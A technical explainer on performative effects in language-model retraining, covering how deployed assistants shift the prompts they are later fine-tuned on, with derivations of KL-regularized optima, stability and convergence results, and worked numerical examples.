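# How deployed language models change the prompts they are later trained on

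## How user conversations become training data

Companies that offer large language models to the public, usually as chat assistants, regularly replace them with newer versions trained partly on what people typed to the older ones. A released model can therefore affect its successor's training data. It attracts some users and puts others off, and those who stay learn what it is good for. Researchers use the term performativity for cases where a model changes the data it has to fit. Most of the theory was developed for predictive models such as credit scores and traffic forecasts, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) also lists chatbots and AI assistants as examples. The usual theory of how language models learn from human feedback leaves performativity out.

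### One round of the loop

For example, a company might release version 1 of an assistant that helps people with writing and programming, and log the conversations. After some weeks, staff sample prompts from the log and have the model write several responses to each. They collect ratings of those responses from people, or from a second model that imitates people's ratings, and adjust the assistant so that highly rated responses become more likely. The company releases the result as version 2 and starts logging new conversations. One such cycle is called a retraining round.

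Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) call this regime "batch online" in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a paper from Meta, and describe it as the "common production pattern". It is online because the model that generates the data changes from round to round, and batch because each round trains on a fixed dataset, which a company might collect during a trial release lasting days or weeks. In an early form of the loop, the developers of Claude and Llama 2 fine-tuned their models weekly and collected new comparisons from crowdworkers using each new model, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Some companies now run the loop on conversations with the public. A poor release can drive those users away, but it doesn't reduce the number of crowdworkers, who return because they are paid.

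### Fine-tuning as a contextual bandit

In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, picks an action, and receives a reward for that action alone. The next context does not depend on the learner's actions. Theorists apply this framework to language models by treating the prompt x as the context and the whole response y as the action. The model is then a policy π, which gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The reward r(x,y) measures how good response y is for prompt x. Usually nobody observes this reward directly. Instead, people compare two responses, and under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer one to the other depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

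Maximising reward alone works badly. Xiong and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest "safety reward" would tend never to answer anything, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention models that sprinkle bold type and emoji to please an imperfect learned reward. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy π₀, the model from which fine-tuning starts:

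J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − τ · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ], with x ~ d₀ and y ~ π(·|x).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities to responses to a prompt, and it grows as they differ more. The KL weight τ sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

The best policy has a closed form. Fix a prompt x and let Z(x) be the sum of π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ) over all responses. Write q(y|x) for π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ)/Z(x), which is a probability distribution. A few lines of algebra turn the contribution of prompt x to the objective into

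τ · log Z(x) − τ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ).

Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies at π = q. That gives the per-prompt solution

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/τ ).

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The better response's probability rises to 73 per cent with τ = 1, 88 per cent with τ = 0.5, and more than 99.99 per cent with τ = 0.1. Every response that the reference policy could produce keeps a nonzero probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, fine-tuning multiplies or divides any response's probability by at most exp(1/τ), or about 7.4 at τ = 0.5. The solution assumes that the policy can choose its answer to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt,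 so it can only approximate this solution.

### Where the prompts come from

The training objective represents prompts as x ~ d₀, meaning that each prompt x is an independent draw from a distribution d₀. Wu and colleagues note that theorists commonly make this assumption. Theorists keep it even when they study repeated training. In each round, the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues updates the policy, draws a new batch of prompts, samples two responses to each, and collects a preference between them. The responses come from newly updated policies, but the prompts come from the same d₀ in every round.

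Zhao and colleagues use a coverage coefficient to bound the number of ratings that training needs. The coefficient compares a learned reward's error on any single prompt and response with its average error on prompts from d₀ and responses from π₀. If the prompts in round 50 look nothing like those in round 1, a guarantee about the average error in round 1 doesn't apply to the round 50 prompts.

For a fixed list of prompts the convention is harmless. For the log of a public assistant it is an empirical claim, and the way to drop it is to let the distribution depend on the policy. Write d(π) for the prompt distribution that appears once policy π is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the general device, a distribution map from models to the data they bring about, and their work founded the field of that name. Write V(π, d) for the objective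 above when prompts come from d. A retraining round then takes the policy now in use, πₜ, to

πₜ₊₁ = the policy π that maximises V(π, d(πₜ)).

The distribution map is a strong simplification. It has no memory, so releasing the same model twice must bring the same prompts both times, whatever happened in between. It also describes only the state after people have finished adjusting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), notes that this adjustment may take hours for drivers with a new navigation system and years for loan applicants. An assistant whose maker replaces it every month may never reach that state. Some extensions make the next distribution depend on the last one as well as on the model. In the original theory, the map also depends on the model's exact parameters, which users of a chat assistant don't see, so making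 it depend on π, the model's behaviour, is more natural here. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had collected a distribution map from real deployments. Experiments in the field use either an invented map or a real dataset with an invented response added.

### Who arrives, what they ask, how they rate

A release can change the next round's data through three channels, and d(π) covers two of them. Suppose the users fall into groups, such as programmers and novelists. Then

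d(π) = Σ w(g,π) · d(g,π), summed over groups g,

where w(g,π) is the group's share of the prompts and d(g,π) is the mix of prompts that its members send. If version 2 writes worse code, programmers drift off and w changes. If version 2 can read a whole manuscript, the novelists stop asking for synonyms and start pasting in chapters, and d(g,π) changes although the same people are there. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a counterpart of each in the older literature: models in which a deployment alters only the proportions of groups in the user base, and models of strategic behaviour, in which loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit the bank's scoring rule.

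The remaining channel is rating feedback, in which using a model changes how people judge a given answer to a given prompt. The survey compares this to a school district that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate and spends money on them. The pupils' records stay the same, but their outcomes change. For language models, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents taste as a vector that moves, each round, a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the newest model's output. It cites findings that AI help changes the tone and vocabulary of people's writing, and that biased writing assistants shift users' opinions on the topic. These findings make a drift in ratings plausible, but they measure what people write and believe, not how they rate answers.

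The arrival and question channels change how often a prompt counts but not its reward r(x,y). Rating feedback replaces r with a reward that depends on the deployed policy, so the solution for a prompt changes even if the prompt's frequency doesn't. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) similarly splits the environment's response into a reward map and a map for how situations follow one another. These effects are harder to separate in a real log, because the reward for a prompt is an average over the people who sent it. If beginners replace experts, the same explanation of a sorting algorithm may earn higher ratings even though no one's opinion has changed.

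### Inside a conversation and between releases

Prompts also depend on the model in a more familiar way, because a user's second message depends on the first response. An existing framework, the Markov decision process, covers this case by describing a learner whose actions influence which state comes next. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) applies it to chat, with the transcript so far as the state and the next response as the action. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) obtain the contextual bandit as the special case of a conversation with one turn. They then drop the opening prompt from their notation, "since contexts are independent". Jiang and colleagues likewise draw the first message from a distribution P₀, and each later message from a rule P that depends on the transcript and the latest response.

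In all three set-ups, the policy affects which transcripts exist by turn three, but not P₀ or P. With dependence between releases, P₀ and P change too. P₀ becomes P₀(π) because different people start conversations or start them with different requests, and P becomes P(π) because users have learned to respond to the assistant differently. For example, if someone gets a bad answer about tax in March and doesn't return in April, P₀ changes, but their absence doesn't appear in any transcript.

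Real pipelines can mix the two kinds of dependence. If a company samples turns from the middle of logged conversations and trains on them as if they were independent prompts, each prompt x contains text written by the old assistant. The prompt distribution then depends on the policy even if P₀ stays fixed.

The division fits current practice, where the objective treats each logged conversation as a separate draw. A theorist could still call it arbitrary by stretching the episode to cover a user's whole history, so that coming back in April is one more transition. Perdomo and colleagues grant that any problem of performative prediction can be recast as reinforcement learning or as a bandit problem, but they think this discards the structure that makes the problem tractable. Part of that structure is information, since a bandit learner sees only a score for the action it took, whereas a company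 that releases a model sees the full distribution of prompts that follows.

### Stable and optimal policies

Once the data depend on the policy, "the best policy" can mean two things. A policy is performatively stable if it is already the best one for the prompts that its own release produces:

πₛ maximises V(π, d(πₛ)) over π.

A policy is performatively optimal if it does best when each candidate faces the prompts that it would itself produce:

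πₒ maximises V(π, d(π)) over π.

Drivers read a published traffic forecast and choose their routes in response. The forecast is stable if no other forecast would better match the resulting traffic. It is optimal if no other forecast would have had a smaller error had it been published instead. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) gives the same two definitions for policies in general. Retraining leaves a stable policy unchanged, and repeated retraining leads to a stable policy if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

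Perdomo and colleagues use a coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. The model predicts ½ + θX, where θ is its parameter, so ε measures how much the prediction affects the coin. Under squared loss, the stable parameter is μ/(1−ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1−2ε). If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.83, but the true probability is then 0.77. Its expected loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coin therefore easier to predict.

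The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this second route to a low loss "steering" and contrasts it with "learning", which means fitting the data as they currently are. An assistant could steer by driving users away. Suppose half the prompts are about code, with an average value of 0.9, and half are about law, with an average of 0.4, so the overall average is 0.65. A new version that scores only 0.3 on law drives away most of the people with legal questions, and code grows to 90 per cent of the prompts. The overall average rises to 0.84, even though no one receives a better answer than before.

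A company can test for stability using only its current log, by retraining on it and checking whether a better policy turns up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data it generates never contradict it. To test for optimality, the company would have to know which prompts every other possible assistant would have received, and the released assistant's log does not contain them.

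## When a new mix of prompts leaves the best policy unchanged

If a release drives away most of the programmers who use an assistant, code might fall from 90 per cent of its prompts to 10 per cent. Under three idealised conditions, the next round of fine-tuning still produces the same model as the old mix would have. The model must be able to choose its answer to each prompt separately, the company must have unlimited data, and the old and new mixes must have common support, which means that every prompt that matters appears in every round, however rarely.

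The proof is short. Write d(x) for the share of prompt x in the prompt distribution d, and v(x,π) for the expected reward on x minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy on x. The objective is then

V(π,d) = Σ d(x) · v(x,π), summed over prompts x.

How the policy answers x affects only the term for x, so the best policy maximises each term separately. Multiplying a term by a positive number d(x) does not change which distribution of answers maximises it. As long as d(x) is above zero, the best distribution of answers to x is q(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ), the solution from the previous section, which does not depend on d. Textbook treatments such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) state the problem for a single prompt, so the mix does not come up.

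Take again the prompt with two equally likely responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, at τ = 1. If p is the probability of the better response, the prompt contributes

d(x) · [ p − p·ln(2p) − (1−p)·ln(2(1−p)) ].

The slope of this expression with respect to p is d(x)·[1 − ln(p/(1−p))], which is zero when the odds are e to 1, or p = 0.731. Raising the share d(x) from 10 to 90 per cent makes the curve nine times as tall but leaves its peak at p = 0.731.

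Retraining therefore gives πₜ₊₁ = q for any πₜ, however strongly people reacted to it, provided they changed only which prompts arrived. The loop reaches its only performatively stable policy in one round. That policy need not be performatively optimal, because steering people toward different prompts can still raise the average.

Hardt proves the same invariance for two other kinds of training. In the first, a model predicts a number, such as how long a visitor will watch a video, and retraining minimises squared error. Deployment may change the distribution of features (here, which videos visitors see) in any way that preserves common support. The best prediction at each feature value is the average outcome there, regardless of how often that value appears. Hardt also lets the average outcome depend partly on the deployed prediction, which is a form of rating feedback, and the next section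 covers the strong convergence result that follows. The second kind is next-token prediction. For each context (the text so far), cross-entropy loss is smallest when the model's distribution over next tokens matches the distribution in the data, regardless of how often that context appears. The result covers supervised fine-tuning on logged answers as well as the pretraining of a new model.

Adding up the previous section's formula for a single prompt over the whole mix gives an identity that Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, also prove:

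V(q,d) − V(π,d) = τ · Σ d(x) · KL( π(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ).

The share d(x) determines how much a mistake on prompt x adds to the total loss. A model that makes no mistakes has zero loss whatever the shares are, so changing them does not affect it. If a model has to make mistakes on some prompts, the shares determine which ones.

### Prompts that share weights

A network uses one set of weights for every prompt, so an update that improves one answer can worsen another. If no setting of the weights produces q on every prompt, the best compromise favors the more frequent prompts. The next section works through this case for two groups of users.

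Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, call two prompts negatively interfering when a small update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other. One of their experiments is close to a direct test of whether the mix of prompts matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to raise "pass@8", the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a mathematics problem is correct. This is equivalent to ordinary training on single attempts with each problem's gradient weighted by 8(1−p)⁷, where p is the current success rate on that problem. The weight is never negative, so a model that could treat every problem separately would improve on single attempts too. Over five runs of 500 training steps, pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent, but the success rate on single attempts fell from 70.1 to 67.7 per cent.

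Only the effective weights of the prompts changed, not the prompts themselves, so this result is good evidence that sharing parameters across prompts matters. It probably overstates the effect of a shift in traffic, though. A problem that the model solves one time in ten gets nearly five million times the weight of one that it solves nine times in ten, and few changes in a user base are that lopsided. Training also adjusted only a small add-on of 2.6 million parameters, which may make it harder for the model to learn from one prompt without affecting its answers to others.

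Statisticians study the same question as covariate shift, where the inputs change frequency but the right answer to each input does not. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes the standard result that ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting needs no correction for the shift if the class of models contains the truth, but a correction can help if the class does not. In simulations in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), a model flexible enough to represent the true curve did as well without a correction as with one. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is presumably nearer to the flexible end, but nobody can check that its class contains q.

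If training stops early, the mix of prompts affects even a perfectly flexible model. Hardt shows that when a model is deployed after a single gradient step of retraining, how far that step moves it depends on how common each feature is, although the policy it is moving toward does not. In the two-response example, with the log-odds of the better response as the only parameter, one gradient step of size 1 from the reference policy raises the better response's probability to 0.556 if the prompt makes up 90 per cent of the mix, but only to 0.506 if it makes up 10 per cent. With enough training, both would approach 0.731. Fine-tuning runs are finite, so part of the effect of a new mix may be that the policy has moved less far toward its optimum on some prompts.

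### Rare prompts and prompts that stop coming

With limited data, a rare prompt gets few ratings. Suppose a company collects 10,000 comparisons, and the prompt from the example accounts for 10 per cent of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer the better response 73.1 per cent of the time, and 1,000 comparisons pin down the reward gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.07. Fine-tuning on an estimate one standard error too low or too high gives the better response a probability of 0.72 or 0.74. If the prompt accounts for 0.1 per cent, ten comparisons leave a standard error of about 0.7, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.57 and 0.85. (Real models do better than this when a rare prompt resembles common ones, because they generalise.)

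A guarantee about average performance can hold even when a policy does badly on a rare type of prompt. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, the number of ratings needed to come within δ of the best objective grows only like 1/δ when δ is small, whereas earlier analyses gave 1/δ². But δ is an average over d₀. An average shortfall of 0.01 could come entirely from a shortfall of 1 on a type of prompt that makes up 1 per cent of the traffic. If that type grew to half of the traffic, the average shortfall would become 0.5. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a bound of this form for regression, in which the error after a shift is at most the error before it times the largest factor by which any input can become more common. The factor remains even when the model class contains the true function.

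Even with common support in the population, a sample can miss some types of prompt. A type that makes up 0.01 per cent of prompts will be missing from more than a third of samples of 10,000.

When a prompt disappears completely from the training data, the objective has no term for it, so every answer to it scores equally well. Suppose the example prompt appears in round 1 but not in round 2, and the company starts each round from the same reference policy. The better response has probability 0.731 after round 1 and 0.5 again after round 2, because nothing in the second dataset moves it away from the reference. In a real network, training on other prompts would shift this probability to some other value.

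The loss of a group of prompts can also become permanent. If people with tax questions leave because the answers are bad, no tax prompts reach the log, the next model gets no training on tax, and those people have no reason to return. Any model whose tax answers are bad enough to keep them away, and which is otherwise best for the remaining users, is performatively stable. So a loop that has one stable policy under common support may have many without it.

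How much a network forgets seems to depend on the training method. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code in turn, without access to data from earlier tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given answers, accuracy was on average 23.1 per cent below that of the starting model. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, it was 24.9 per cent above. Reinforcement learning changed the weights much less, and its changes for different tasks were almost at right angles to each other, so they hardly interfered.

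Much of the drop in the supervised average comes from logic, which fell from 31 to 9 per cent, while mathematics fell only from 83.1 to 78.2. The result is somewhat reassuring for companies that use reinforcement learning on live traffic, but the experiment had four stages and checkable answers, whereas a public assistant goes through many rounds with learned, noisy rewards.

### An average budget for leaving the reference

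The invariance argument keeps τ fixed. Many developers instead decide how far the new policy may move from the reference and adjust τ accordingly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, did this for some experiments because runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes reached quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. The researchers raised or lowered the penalty by up to 2 per cent at a time until the divergence hit a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes such adjustment as common.

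When the average KL divergence is limited, the best policy can depend on the prompt mix. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, maximises reward while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the prompt distribution, below a limit. The solution has the familiar exponential form, but a multiplier replaces τ. The multiplier is chosen so that the average divergence equals the limit, so it depends on which prompts arrive.

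To see the size of the effect, we add to the example a second type of prompt, for which all responses earn the same reward. The best policy matches the reference on these prompts and uses none of the KL budget, so the whole budget goes to the first type. We set the budget to 0.05 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The table compares this budget with a fixed τ of 1.

| Share of the first type | Better response, τ fixed at 1 | Average KL, τ fixed at 1 | Better response, budget 0.05 | τ that the budget implies |
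|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.731 | 0.100 | 0.665 | 1.46 |
| 10% | 0.731 | 0.011 | 0.952 | 0.34 |

At a 90 per cent share, the first type can have a divergence of only 0.05/0.9, or 0.056. At 10 per cent it can have 0.5. Below about 7 per cent the limit no longer constrains the policy, and the best policy gives the better response a probability of 1. People who send the first type of prompt therefore get a much more aggressively optimised answer because other people have started asking about something else. This benefits them if the learned reward is right, but if it is wrong, fine-tuning exploits its errors more.

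Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning models that succeeded without an explicit one. In theory, the prompt mix then no longer affects the best policy wherever a prompt has a single best response, because the best policy always gives that response. In practice, how far training moves the policy depends on when the run stops, and by then the policy has moved further on frequent prompts.

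### An anchor that moves

So far π₀ has been the same model in every round. A company might instead fine-tune version 3 from version 2, with version 2 as the reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in iterative direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives a reason to update the reference, arguing that a fixed one can fail late in training, when the preferred responses are ones the original model would almost never have produced.

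With a moving anchor, each round multiplies the odds again. Starting from the uniform reference with τ = 1, the odds of the better response are e after one round, e² after two and e³ after three. Its probability rises from 0.731 to 0.881 to 0.953, even though the prompts and raters stay the same and users don't react. K rounds produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of τ/K. Shu and colleagues identify this repeated step with policy mirror descent, a standard optimisation method.

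Within any one round, the best policy still doesn't depend on the prompts' shares of the mix. Over several rounds, it depends on which rounds include each prompt. A prompt that appears in rounds 1 and 3 but not in round 2 ends at 0.881, while one that appears in all three ends at 0.953. The loop also has different stable points. A policy that is its own reference is stable only if all the responses it can still produce to a given prompt earn the same reward, so a model that starts with responses of unequal reward keeps shifting probability toward the better ones.

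Updating the reference model each round also amplifies errors in the learned reward. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward wrongly favours one by 0.2. That response has a probability of 0.55 after one round and 0.88 after ten. *TPMM-DPO* makes the same point about noisy preferences, which distort one model and then, through the reference, the objective for the next. This confounds studies of successive versions of an assistant, because answers that grow more uniform from release to release could reflect users adapting to the model, but a moving reference produces the same pattern even if users don't adapt.

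### Reweighting the log and keeping old prompts

Importance weighting is the classic way to correct for a shifted mix. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces it to Shimodaira in 2000. The company picks a target mix, such as the one it had before a release, and multiplies each logged prompt's contribution to training by its target share divided by its logged share. If code is 10 per cent of the log and 50 per cent of the target, each code prompt counts five times. The weighted average over the log then equals the unweighted average over the target.

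Under the idealised conditions, weighting the prompts doesn't change the best policy, because the weights cancel just as the shares did. Weighting helps when prompts compete for capacity. It also corrects the problem with the KL budget if the company applies the weights to the divergence as well as the reward. In the example with two types of prompt, weighting both logs to an even split gives the better response a probability of 0.72, whether the first type made up 90 or 10 per cent of the traffic. Weighting has no effect on a moving anchor.

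Reweighting logged prompts to match a target mix makes estimates noisier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 logged prompts are about law and the target share for law is one half. Each law prompt then gets a weight of 50 and every other prompt a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is only about 40, by the usual formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. A common compromise raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root raises the effective sample size to about 600, but law then carries only 9 per cent of the total weight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best degree of correction depends on things the analyst doesn't know, such as the severity of the shift and how far the model class is from the truth.

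Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the influence fades with more training if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Their networks were classifiers, and fine-tuning with a KL penalty may stop well before that point, so the finding applies only loosely to language models.

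In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) use a variant that doesn't require choosing a target mix. They train against the worst mix within a set distance of the logged one, by giving extra weight to the prompts in each batch that the model currently handles worst. This is useful if the company cannot predict how its users' prompts will change, but it still only redistributes weight among prompts in the batch.

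The other repair is to keep a store of older prompts and mix some into every round. Each kind of prompt in the store then keeps a positive share in every later round, which restores common support for those kinds. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on all four tasks mixed together raised accuracy 7.4 per cent above that of the starting model, compared with the 23.1 per cent loss when the tasks came in sequence.

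Keeping old answers in the training data slows a model's return to the human distribution more than keeping old prompts does. Hardt analyses a pool of training text that keeps everything, including what earlier models wrote. Suppose half of each round's new data is fresh human text and half is the current model's output. If each round trains only on the new data, the distance from the human distribution halves every time and is below a tenth of its starting value after four rounds. If the pool keeps everything and began at the size of one round's additions, the same reduction takes more than 100 rounds. A company can avoid most of this slowdown by storing only the prompts and collecting new responses and ratings for them each round, but this costs money and the stored prompts slowly go out of date.

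Neither importance weighting nor a store of old logs can recover a prompt that was never logged. Importance weighting has no example to reweight, and computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. Old logs contain only what people thought worth asking earlier assistants. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that methods based on importance weighting can fail catastrophically when the logging policy never tried some of the actions, and the same arithmetic applies to prompts.

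Missing actions have a direct remedy. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) learn what they can from the log and then try the unlogged actions on live traffic. An assistant can likewise try a response it has never given. Because it can't make someone ask a question, the company would have to collect missing prompts by finding the people who stayed away or paying others to guess what they would have typed.

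## When repeated retraining settles down

A model that can treat every prompt separately reaches its stable policy in one round, but one that has to compromise between prompts can keep changing, because each compromise changes the mix of prompts and the new mix requires a new one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop converges if the data respond weakly enough to each release. Later work relaxes some of their assumptions, and with one kind of rating feedback the loop can converge even when the data respond strongly.

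### The small-sensitivity theorem

The theorem applies to a model with parameters θ, which the company trains by minimising a loss on the current data. It has three assumptions, each with its own constant.

Strong convexity, with constant μ, means that the loss curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is μ. Every dataset then has exactly one best model. (This μ is unrelated to the one in the coin example.) Smoothness, with constant L, means that the gradient of the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, and by at most L per unit of change in θ. Sensitivity, with constant ε, limits how much people react to a model's release. If the parameters of two models are a distance D apart, the data distributions that follow their release differ by at most εD in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that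 probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below μ/L, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εL/μ. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes up to 66 rounds, or five and a half years of monthly releases. Convergence close to the threshold may therefore be too slow to matter in practice.

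The proof compares two retraining steps. Take two models, θ and θ′, and let m and m′ be the models that retraining produces from the data that each brings about. On the data from θ′, the gradient of the average loss is zero at m′, because m′ is the best model there. Now switch to the data from θ. They differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so the gradient at m′ is now at most εL‖θ − θ′‖. But on these data the gradient is zero at m, and strong convexity makes it grow by at least μ for each unit of distance from m. At m′ it is therefore at least μ‖m − m′‖. Putting the two bounds together gives

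‖m − m′‖ ≤ (εL/μ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

(If the best model lies on the edge of the permitted range, the gradient there may not be zero, but a similar inequality replaces that condition.) Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together when εL/μ is below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to that model.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the threshold is tight. Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's prediction and can be any number. Under squared loss, L equals μ, so the threshold is ε = 1, and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1 they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable prediction exists. With ε = 2 there is a stable prediction at −1, but retraining gives 1, 3, 7 and moves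 further from it each time.

Strong convexity is also necessary. In another of their examples, the loss is y·θ, a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best response to a positive y is θ = −1. That makes y negative, and the best response becomes θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. When the data is fixed, a lack of strong convexity slows training but does not stop it from reaching a best model.

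These examples show that retraining can fail above the threshold, not that it usually does. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's scoring model, and only the weakest reaction they tried, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adapted the simulation, and retraining also converged at ε = 1 and ε = 25.

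### Two groups and one shared setting

Suppose an assistant has a single setting θ, between 0 and 1, for how detailed its answers are. One group of users wants brief answers (θ = 0) and another wants detailed ones (θ = 1). Each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the setting they want. After a release, the share of users who want detail becomes

p(θ) = ½ + s·(θ − ½), clipped to the range 0 to 1.

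The number s measures how strongly people react. With s = 0.5, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the share from 50 to 60 per cent.

If a share p of current users want detail, the average loss of a setting θ′ is (1 − p)·θ′² + p·(1 − θ′)², which is smallest at θ′ = p. Retraining therefore sets θ to the current share. The loss has a second derivative of 2, so the theorem's μ is 2. The gradient of the loss, 2(θ − z) for a user who wants z, changes by 2 when z changes by 1, so L = 2. The data from two releases differ only in the share, which moves by at most s·|θ − θ′|, so ε = s. The threshold ε = μ/L is therefore at s = 1.

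If θ starts at 0.6 and s = 0.5, the next settings are 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5125, and the distance to ½ halves each round, as the theorem predicts. With s = 1.5, the settings are 0.65, 0.725, 0.8375 and then 1, where everyone who remains wants detail and the setting stops changing. If θ had started at 0.4, it would have ended at 0, with only the other group left. The midpoint is still stable in the formal sense, but any departure from it grows by half each round. At s = 1, every setting is stable because retraining leaves it unchanged.

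For s below 1, retraining always ends at the midpoint, where it serves both groups equally. By the company's own measure this can be the worst possible result. Substituting p(θ) into the average loss gives the loss that each model meets on the users its own release attracts:

¼ + (1 − 2s)·(θ − ½)².

This quantity, the loss of a model on the data it brings about, is called performative risk. The midpoint has the lowest risk when s is below ½, because the bracket 1 − 2s is then positive, and the highest when s is above ½. At s = 0.8, retraining settles at the midpoint, θ = ½, where the loss is 0.25, although the loss at θ = 1 is 0.10.

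| Reaction s | Retraining from 0.6 ends at | Loss there | Lowest loss of any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25, at 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10, at 0 or 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0, at 0 or 1 |

The setting θ = 1 achieves its low loss by steering. The share of people who want brief answers falls from half to 10 per cent, and the average no longer counts those who left. Retraining does not find this option when s = 0.8, because in each round it looks for the best setting for the people who are currently there. When s = 1.5 it ends up at the same place without looking for it. Whether a company should prefer the stable setting or the optimal one therefore depends on whether the people who would leave matter to it, which the loss function doesn't record. (Models of user retention, covered in a later section, change this outcome with exploration or worst-case training.)

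### How far the stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Kε/μ apart, where K is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Let D be the distance between the stable model and the optimal model. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least μD²/2. Moving to the optimal model's own data can lower its loss by at most KεD, because the data move by at most εD. The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, so μD²/2 ≤ KεD, which gives D ≤ 2Kε/μ.

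In the two-group example K = 2, so the bound is 2s. At s = 0.8 the bound is 1.6, which is wider than the whole range of settings. The bound only rules anything out when s is below ¼, although the stable and optimal settings coincide up to s = ½. The theorem is therefore reassuring for weak reactions but nearly uninformative for moderate ones, even though retraining still converges.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, give a case with a different cause, in which the spread of the data depends on the model. A prediction θ shifts the outcomes' average by mθ and their standard deviation by vθ. Retraining fits the prediction to the average outcome but ignores that a different prediction would have made outcomes less scattered. The stable prediction's loss exceeds the optimal one's by a fraction v²/(1 − m)², so at m = v = 0.5 it is twice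 as high. A penalty on the size of θ can move the stable prediction to the optimum, but the right strength depends on m, v and the outcomes' baseline average and spread, which a company would have to estimate first.

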